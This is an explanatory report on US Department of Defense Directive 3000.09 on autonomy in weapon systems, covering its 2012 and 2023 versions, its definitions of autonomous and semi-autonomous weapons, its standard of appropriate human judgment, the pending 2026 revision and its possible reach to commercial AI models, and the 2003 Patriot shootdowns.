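# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09: review and testing of autonomous weapons, and whether it covers commercial AI models

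## What the directive is, where it came from and which version is in force

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy for its own weapons that use software to do part of the work of finding and attacking a target. It covers weapons ranging from homing missiles that chase a target an operator has picked to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets by themselves once activated. Designers must build all of these so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and all must undergo rigorous testing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (release for operational use).

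The Department of Defense issued the first version in November 2012. The version in force in early December 2026 is its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the department does not appear to have published one. Recent documents often call the department the Department of War, a secondary title under an executive order of September 2025.

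### Legal status

A directive is one of several kinds of documents, called issuances, through which the Department of Defense sets its own rules. The *DoD Issuances Website* describes issuances as codifying policies, responsibilities, delegations of authority, and procedures for carrying out federal law and presidential orders. Directive 3000.09 binds all of the department's own components, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, and the defense agencies.

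Companies are not on that list, so the directive affects firms that build weapons or AI models only indirectly, through the Pentagon's requirements for the products it buys. The directive does not cover other government bodies either. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. The directive also gives manufacturers and civilians injured by a weapon no means of enforcing it.

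The department can rewrite the directive without a vote of Congress. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), in effect since January 20, 2026, contains the current procedures for drafting, coordinating, approving and publishing such documents.

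The 2012 version used "shall" for many of its requirements. The 2023 version replaced it with "will", which Human Rights Watch read as weaker. A Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that the department had only followed its style guide, which does not allow "shall". That explanation is believable because the 2023 version keeps "must" for the senior approvals, where weaker wording would have mattered most.

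### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21, 2012. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it and later annotated the 2023 version in his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The 2012 directive's stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. Patriot air-defense launchers had already fired in error in 2003, according to the news site Breaking Defense's coverage of the reissue. At the time of the 2012 directive, no other country had published such a detailed policy.

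In May 2017 the Department of Defense issued Change 1 to the 2012 directive. In the amended text, the department describes the changes as administrative updates to organizational titles and references.

A Pentagon deadline prompted the 2023 reissue, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved. Rules at the time required the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive within ten years. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office did the rewriting, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, Breaking Defense reported. Horowitz (2025) later wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people had also misunderstood the original. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many Pentagon officials believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. He also cited advances in AI and the war in Ukraine, where jamming had shown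 the weakness of remotely piloted systems.

### What the 2023 reissue changed

The document grew from 15 pages to 24. These are the main differences between the two texts.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | None | AI in weapons must be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles of 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) and its Responsible AI strategy |
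| Chief Digital and AI Officer | No such office | Monitors AI in weapons, issues guidance on testing it, helps write testable requirements |
| Help with the senior review | None | A standing working group and a one-page flow chart |
| Approving officials | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy and Vice Chairman at both stages, with the research under secretary before development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding |
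| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when a fresh review is due | Fresh review if algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Local defense of crewed bases and platforms | Also networked defense, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
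| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets if the link fails | No such rule, but a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |
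| Systems outside the directive | Cyber systems, unarmed uncrewed platforms, mines and some munitions | Also any autonomous system that is not a weapon system |

The revised directive kept much of the earlier version. It left the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment unchanged, which Scharre thought important because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. It also kept the substance of the definition of an autonomous weapon system, the two-stage approval, and the Deputy Secretary's power to waive that approval.

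Officials played down the changes in the reissue. Horowitz described them as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon news story reprinted by ASDNews, states that the core of the directive remained unchanged. Human Rights Watch, which wanted a much stricter policy, agreed that the department had not radically changed it.

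That is right about the structure but understates a few of the details. Scharre noted that under the old text, the Pentagon needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon, such as the Aegis air-defense system, on an uncrewed vessel. Under the new text it does not, provided the weapon defends the vessel and attacks equipment rather than people. The geographic limit, by contrast, makes the directive stricter. Scharre took it to mean that the department cannot field a weapon that can roam without limits on time and place.

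Critics also said some of the new wording was looser. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of "sufficient confidence", which the original did not use, and objected that the department had deleted several references to "control". An official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The new definition of "unintended engagement" covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. Human Rights Watch left out the clause on collateral damage when it quoted the definition, so its fear that the definition no longer covered other harm to civilians is less persuasive.

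The clearer procedure may have encouraged weapons developers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was probably meant as a green light to commanders and project managers, who could now see which criteria they had to meet.

### Two common errors

The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says so explicitly, "contrary to a number of news reports", and Horowitz has made the same point both in office and since. Some autonomous weapons need senior approval, which officials may refuse, but the text does not rule out any category in advance, even weapons that target people. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) offers as a natural reading that the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may be true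 of what officials have approved so far, which the Pentagon has not disclosed, but the policy sets no such limit.

The other error is the belief that the directive requires a "human in the loop", usually taken to mean a person who approves each attack. Those words do not appear in the document, and Horowitz writes that the drafters left them out on purpose. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic and it engages them by itself. The commander exercises judgment in authorizing the system's use, and the operator in switching it to automatic, but nobody approves the individual shots.

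Pentagon officials make this mistake too. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that one official said in June 2026 that, according to the directive, the military has never used autonomous functions without a person "in the loop". The military's use of the Phalanx seems to contradict this, and the directive's text does not say it. A company or legislator who relies on such a statement will think the policy guarantees more than it does.

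### Foundation models and the question of reach

The department wrote both versions with weapons in mind. It now also buys foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. According to NOTUS, such systems can analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the department took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

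The 2023 directive took effect about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its rules and definitions do not mention foundation models, but they require rigorous testing of "AI capabilities" that form part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The same commercial product can run in a drone's targeting computer, give an officer a ranked list of targets, or draft supply orders. The directive applies to weapon systems and since 2023 has expressly excluded autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. How far it covers a commercial model therefore depends on when the model becomes part of a weapon system and which requirements can then sensibly apply to it.

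### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. Section 3(a) orders the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and calls for a yearly review to keep up with the capabilities of AI systems. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

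The memorandum does not specify which provisions should change. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to be consistent with the policy in section 2, much of which concerns commercial AI. That section calls for giving national security staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models without delay, and for using contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on. It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. An update that follows this policy could address foundation models directly, and could as easily speed their adoption as add checks on them.

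Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of such a fast rewrite. In the letter, which DefenseScoop obtained for *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he raised concerns about friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemy manipulation of hastily fielded weapons. He also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems, which inform military decisions but do not release weapons themselves. In late July the revision was still pending, and Just Security urged the department to use it to decide how the directive should categorize AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions.

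The September deadline passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by December 2, 2026. On that date, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a timetable for a new command that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027. The milestones in that report do not include a new Directive 3000.09. The department could have finished a version without releasing it, but it cleared both earlier versions for publication. NSPM-11 does not suspend the existing directive while the update is pending, so the 2023 text remains in force.

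## Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

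The category matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, while autonomous ones do unless an exemption applies.

The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the directive's definitions as based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on the weapon's technological sophistication. Gregory Allen made a similar point about the 2012 version in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The definitions do not mention machine learning, because ordinary software is enough to let some weapons choose targets. Allen gives the example of a hypersonic missile that uses AI to improve its flight path. Engineers would say it had become more autonomous, but its category under the directive would stay the same. By the same reasoning, putting a commercial AI model into a weapon does not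 make the weapon autonomous unless the model takes over selecting targets.

### What counts as selecting a target

The glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The Department of Defense's 2012 text defined it as the "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged", which more plainly described a decision. "Identification" is less clear because the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets". The distinction between recognizing a tank and choosing to attack it now depends on the words "for engagement".

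International lawyers have not settled the meaning of the term either. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. If an operator orders a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain description and it finds one, the selection could be either the operator's choice of description or the weapon's choice of vehicle. In NATO's planned strikes, selection has many steps, including locating candidates, checking that they are lawful targets, ranking them, and confirming their identity just before the attack. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last few steps, such as matching an object against a profile that people wrote in advance.

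Under the directive, that is enough to make a weapon autonomous, because of the definition of "specific target group" that the department added in 2023. The term means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. It excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. An operator who picks out a column of tanks on a certain road has therefore selected a target group, but if the operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon makes the selection when it finds one. Scharre called this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion about how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have.

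Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in 2026, objected that the department still does not say how tightly bounded a group of targets must be. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks it is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks, even within the area the brigade assigned. If they attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible.

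The directive offers more guidance here than Tan allows. If the drones had tracked each tank since an operator picked the formation, they would still be attacking what the operator selected. If they had lost track and attacked any tanks they came across, they would be attacking a type of target, which the glossary rules out. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. The hard case is in between, where the drones' software estimates that a tank probably belonged to the original formation, because the directive does not specify how certain that match must be.

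### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

A semi-autonomous weapon can do most of the work of an attack. The glossary gives a list of permitted functions, which it says is not exhaustive:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets
- cueing potential targets to operators, meaning drawing attention to them
- prioritizing selected targets
- timing when to fire
- terminal guidance, meaning steering onto the selected target at the end of the flight

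The condition is that operators keep control over the decision to select targets. None of these functions adds to the set of things the weapon will attack. A drone's camera might find ten vehicles and mark them on a screen. If the operator chooses three, software can decide which to hit first and when to fire, but the weapon still attacks only those three.

The list includes prioritizing targets that an operator has already selected, but not ranking candidates beforehand, although that is close to cueing. A ranked list of suggestions can heavily influence the operator's choice, and Sari notes that automation sometimes leaves the operator only to confirm what the software proposes. The definition sets no minimum time or effort for a selection, so a weapon whose operator approves every suggestion within seconds is still semi-autonomous. Whether that operator exercises enough judgment is a separate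 question under the directive.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, shows how much a weapon can do after a person has chosen the target. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The quadcopters could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. They would count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions if they attacked only what the operators had selected.

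### Homing missiles, loitering munitions and defensive guns

The definitions are harder to apply when a weapon has to find its target after launch. The US paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), written for United Nations talks in Geneva, distinguishes three uses of autonomous functions. They can help a weapon hit a target the operator has already chosen, inform the operator's choice of target, or select and engage targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

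A homing missile that locks on after launch normally belongs to the first group. In the paper's example, an operator identifies an enemy surface-to-air missile system and fires at it. The missile's sensors detect radar emissions, its computer compares them with an onboard library of signatures, and the missile guides itself to the source. The operator has a particular target in mind, but the missile has to find it and could find something else.

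The directive still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets within its "acquisition basket", roughly the area it can search when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on crews firing the missile at a time and place where it is unlikely to pick up a similar object that nobody chose. The definition also accepts some risk of error, since it does not require certainty.

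US officials have not always described these weapons the same way. In a November 2017 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called homing missiles "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons". The passage was about the law of war, not the directive's categories, but a reader could easily mistake the phrase for a classification under the directive.

A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, can use almost the same technique and be fully autonomous. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which its manufacturer acknowledges is an autonomous weapon. CSIS explains that in its autonomous mode, the Harpy can loiter for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and then home in on the source and attack. The operator chooses the kind of radar and the area to search, and the Harpy selects the individual radar.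 The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that operators who set a class of targets often do not know which object the weapon will attack, or where and when.

There is no sharp boundary between the missile and the Harpy. Sari notes that a missile gradually takes on this kind of autonomy if its operators widen the release conditions so that the seeker may pick any member of a class within a search area. The directive does not specify how wide the conditions can be before the missile counts as autonomous. In practice, that would depend on what the operator knew. A crew that had located one radar and fired into an area with no others nearby would have a good claim to have selected it, unlike a crew that fired into the same area because it expected some radar to be there.

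The Phalanx, the Navy's defensive gun, is easier to classify. In automatic mode it is autonomous, even with an operator watching, because the crew may expect an attack but have not selected any particular missile as a target. This matches the third use described in the 2019 paper, whose example is an active protection system that shoots down incoming projectiles.

The Phalanx is operator-supervised because the crew can stop it. The definition requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a stop button that nobody could reach in time would not be enough. But the operator does not need time to veto the first shot.

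The United Kingdom has drawn the line elsewhere. Sari reports that in 2018 it distinguished detecting a target from selecting one. In its view, a system such as the Phalanx detects targets using parameters that a person has set, but does not both detect and select them through its own reasoning. The American definition does not require a weapon to reason, so it does not matter that the Phalanx follows fixed, decades-old rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accordingly lists the Phalanx alongside the Aegis, the Patriot and Harpy-type munitions as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

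### Weapons that can choose targets but are not meant to

The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons appear to overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone seems to meet both definitions if its software can choose targets but its users have orders never to let it do so.

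Tan argues in Just Security that some weapons already count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The main example is the defense company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones. With Anduril's Lattice software, the drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, and Tan believes they could carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", a phrase that usually describes supervised autonomy, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone finds a potential target, the operator must decide whether to attack.

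The Altius does not fully support the claim about doctrine alone, because Tan attributes the restriction to the system's design as well as to operating procedure. It does show that marketing is poor evidence of a weapon's category, since contractors, as Tan notes, describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

A stronger reason for concern is that users may ignore the intended limits. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2 drone, states that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. In 2021 a UN panel described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces, without a data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes. The directive did not apply in Libya, and the facts remain uncertain. But if those analysts are right, users did not operate the drone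 the way STM says it was meant to be used.

The directive still has good reason to consider intention. Many homing missiles can hit an object that nobody selected if a crew fires them carelessly or in the wrong place. A definition based only on capability would classify many ordinary guided missiles as autonomous weapons and require senior officials to review them, even though crews have always used them against targets that a person chose.

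The directive deals with the resulting loophole mainly through a rule on weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The requirement for senior approval expressly includes these weapons. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those "without any modes of operation" in which they are intended to function autonomously. The directive's flow chart includes the question of whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Scharre reads the new language as meaning that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review, and gives the Aegis and the Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes. Both are defensive systems, so other exemptions may apply to them. On that reading, a program office cannot avoid the review by promising that crews will leave the autonomous mode switched off.

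The text is a little weaker than Scharre's summary, because the exemption still depends on what someone intends. If designers build an autonomous setting for crews to use, the weapon plainly has an autonomous mode. It is less clear whether a weapon has one if its software could choose targets but there is no setting for this and no plan to use it. This could become common as developers put general-purpose AI models into drones, because such a model might be able to pick out targets without anyone having decided to build an autonomous weapon.

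Several other rules limit what the military can do with that unused capability:

- The commanders who run US operations must use a weapon in keeping with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They may not use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemptions without senior approval.
- Turning an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one requires a senior review, unless another exemption applies.
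- Pentagon acquisition guidance must require officials to document their finding that a weapon's intended use exempts it from review. They should do this before formal development and again before fielding.

There is also a practical reason for these rules. The United States warned in its 2019 paper that a weapon developed to home in on targets chosen by an operator might cause unanticipated problems if its users later let it find its own targets. Its developers would not have designed or tested it for that use.

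The 2023 version dropped the old rule on lost communications, so coverage of those cases now depends more on the rule on modes. That rule should still cover the obvious case of a drone programmed to start choosing targets when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Such a drone has an autonomous mode, even if its designers expect it to use that mode rarely.

A weapon that can choose targets can therefore stay in the semi-autonomous category through doctrine alone, but it loses the exemption if anyone plans to use that ability. If nobody does, the directive relies on officials to record the intended use honestly and on commanders to keep to it. It does not require the department to publish those records, so outsiders may have no way to check either one.

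### From "human operator" to "operator"

The 2023 version replaced "human operator" and "human-supervised" in the 2012 definitions with "operator" and "operator-supervised". This raised the worry that a machine could now count as the operator. If it could, an AI system might select a weapon's targets and the weapon would still be classified as semi-autonomous.

The glossary rules this out by defining an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Scharre joked that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots", and Sari likewise concludes that the assessment the directive reserves for the operator is a human one. The 2012 glossary had also defined an operator as a person, so the word "human" in "human operator" had always been redundant. The Congressional Research Service still quoted the definition with "human operator" in February 2024, a year after the department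 had replaced it.

The definition of an operator is more useful now that companies are offering AI agents to the military. Scale AI, which Tan cites, describes a future of "agentic warfare" in which such agents propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear which of the directive's categories these agents would fall into. But an operator must be a person, so an AI agent's choice of a target cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous.

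A weapon that is not operating as a semi-autonomous weapon is not necessarily autonomous. Suppose an AI agent at a headquarters selects a target and sends the coordinates to a missile, which strikes them. The missile is not operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, because no operator selected the target, but the missile did not select it either. The agent and missile together meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system only if the agent is part of the weapon system. The glossary refers readers to the department's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system".

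Negotiators in Geneva have been working on wording that would fit this case better. According to Sari, the chair's draft of June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target. Those components could include software that runs far from the missile. The draft excludes systems for which the personnel planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The directive makes a similar distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

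## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Department of Defense applies its rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The directive's glossary defines terms such as "operator" and "target selection", but not any part of this phrase. Readers have to work out its meaning from the rest of the directive and from US government papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons.

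### What the rule covers

The rule requires a weapon's design to make judgment possible, but a commander could still use a well-designed weapon thoughtlessly. Other provisions cover conduct, requiring people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (military orders on when forces may fire). Under the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the directive repeats, personnel are also to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

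The Congressional Research Service describes human judgment "over the use of force" as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military will use a weapon, and adds that it does not require manual control. A person therefore does not have to approve every shot, and much of the judgment can happen before launch. For example, a commander might send an autonomous weapon against an enemy headquarters compound after deciding that the whole compound is a lawful target, checking for civilians nearby and limiting how long the weapon may search. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States' main official explanation of the rule, compares a weapon confined to such a compound with artillery, which forces also aim at areas of land.

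A commander's decision to authorize an attack can go out of date before the weapon strikes. In one of the US paper's examples, the two sides negotiate a ceasefire during that interval. The attack could then count as an unintended engagement, even though the commander had approved the target. The directive's time limits reduce this risk by leaving less time for circumstances to change.

By definition, an operator selects a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, but this alone does not satisfy the rule on human judgment, because the United States distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve its recommendations. In the US view, automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

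### Why the required level varies

The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, operations and even the functions of a single weapon, since a computer may do some of those functions better than a person. The paper explains the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version kept the phrase, and the Congressional Research Service was still quoting this explanation in March 2026.

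Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. The paper gives the examples of the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems, which can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It predicts such situations will become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions. The required level of human involvement can therefore fall over time without any change to the directive's text, and the directive sets no minimum.

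The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) is more specific about what good judgment involves. Whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a lawful target depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the commander properly weighs its assessment against other information, such as intelligence reports, and how urgent the decision is. These are proposed conclusions about the law of war, not tests under the directive, but officials deciding how much human judgment a weapon requires would have good reason to ask the same questions.

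### The supporting duties

Besides the limits on time and area, the directive surrounds the general phrase with more concrete requirements:

- **Interface:** Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it shows which actions they need to take and which the weapon will perform.
- **Feedback:** The weapon must give operators transparent information about its status.
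- **Activation and deactivation:** Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- **Transparency:** Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources.
- **Training:** The military services and defense agencies must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

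Most of these duties date from 2012, but the example about dividing tasks between operator and weapon was added in 2023. The duty on deactivation cannot mean that an operator must always be able to call off an attack, because the directive allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

### "In the loop" and "meaningful human control"

People often confuse the requirement for human judgment with labels that describe a person's place in the firing sequence. The Congressional Research Service uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for autonomous weapons that an operator can stop, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous weapons. The requirement applies to all three.

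Confusing the two can make the military more cautious than its policy requires. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, wrongly said that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement. Gregory Allen of CSIS found it remarkable that an officer working on drone defenses thought the policy forbade a kind of autonomy it expressly exempted from senior review.

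The term "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate and has no agreed definition. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies three widely discussed forms of control: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment where forces use it, and interaction between people and the weapon during use. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgment" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

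The United States has resisted the term "human control" for years. In its 2018 paper, it argued that a focus on control obscures the real aim, which is for weapons to do what commanders and operators intend, and that taking control away from a person can sometimes serve that aim. For example, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot. The US statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) adds that the law of war does not require "human control" as such. In 2018, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will answered the American complaint that the concept was "divisive" by pointing out that most states had come to support it.

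In practice the two approaches overlap. The directive's limits on time and area, and its rules on interfaces, would fit easily among the forms of control that UNIDIR lists. The approaches differ mainly in how they treat weapons that fall short. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, whereas the directive leaves officials to decide how much judgment is appropriate. But "meaningful" is not much more precise than "appropriate", as Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, noted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), an article on a Senate proposal to write the directive into law.

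### Can a weapon fail the standard?

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will determine it. This makes it hard to hold the Pentagon to its policy, because a program office could defend almost any design by arguing that the level of human judgment suited the mission, and outsiders would have no standard for checking that claim.

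The United States replies that a fixed rule would suit some weapons but not others. For example, requiring at least 30 seconds of thought would take far too long for missile defense and allow far too little time for a planned strike on a building in a city. The United States also argues that detailed international standards would soon become obsolete as technology changes.

This is a good argument against setting a single level for all weapons, but a weaker one against setting levels for particular classes, such as ship defenses or drones that hunt vehicles. It also doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish the level it chose for a weapon and its reasons for choosing it.

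A weapon could still fail, because the supporting duties are specific enough to be violated. It would fall short if trained operators could not tell which functions were active, or if a service had not certified its operators. For weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment, which at least requires evidence.

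The directive also partly specifies who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. Senior officials decide for the weapons they review. For the rest, including most semi-autonomous weapons, it is mainly the services and agencies developing them that decide. The criticism is strongest for the weapons senior officials don't review, because an organization that wants a weapon also decides how much human judgment it needs.

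### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The United States says the directive's emphasis on training is based partly on studies of accidental Patriot shootdowns. The cases also show that having a person present may do little to prevent a mistaken attack.

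The Patriot has two modes, as the Army psychologist John Hawley explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 when a Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

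The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. Most of the causes it identified came before that minute:

- The computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They reflected the many types available worldwide, not the known threat from Iraq.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the Patriot, with little attention to spotting false alarms.
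- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its own crew did not know about.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F-18. Hawley writes that the director either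 did not know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. In Hawley's view, the Army had trusted the Patriot naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. The design was also at fault, because automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

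The two cases went wrong in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but had almost no means of questioning the computer's classification. More time would have helped mainly because the computer might have corrected itself. In the other case, the tactical director exercised judgment and chose not to fire yet, but the weapon fired anyway. The 2023 rule that an interface should make clear what the weapon will do by itself addresses this second kind of mistake directly.

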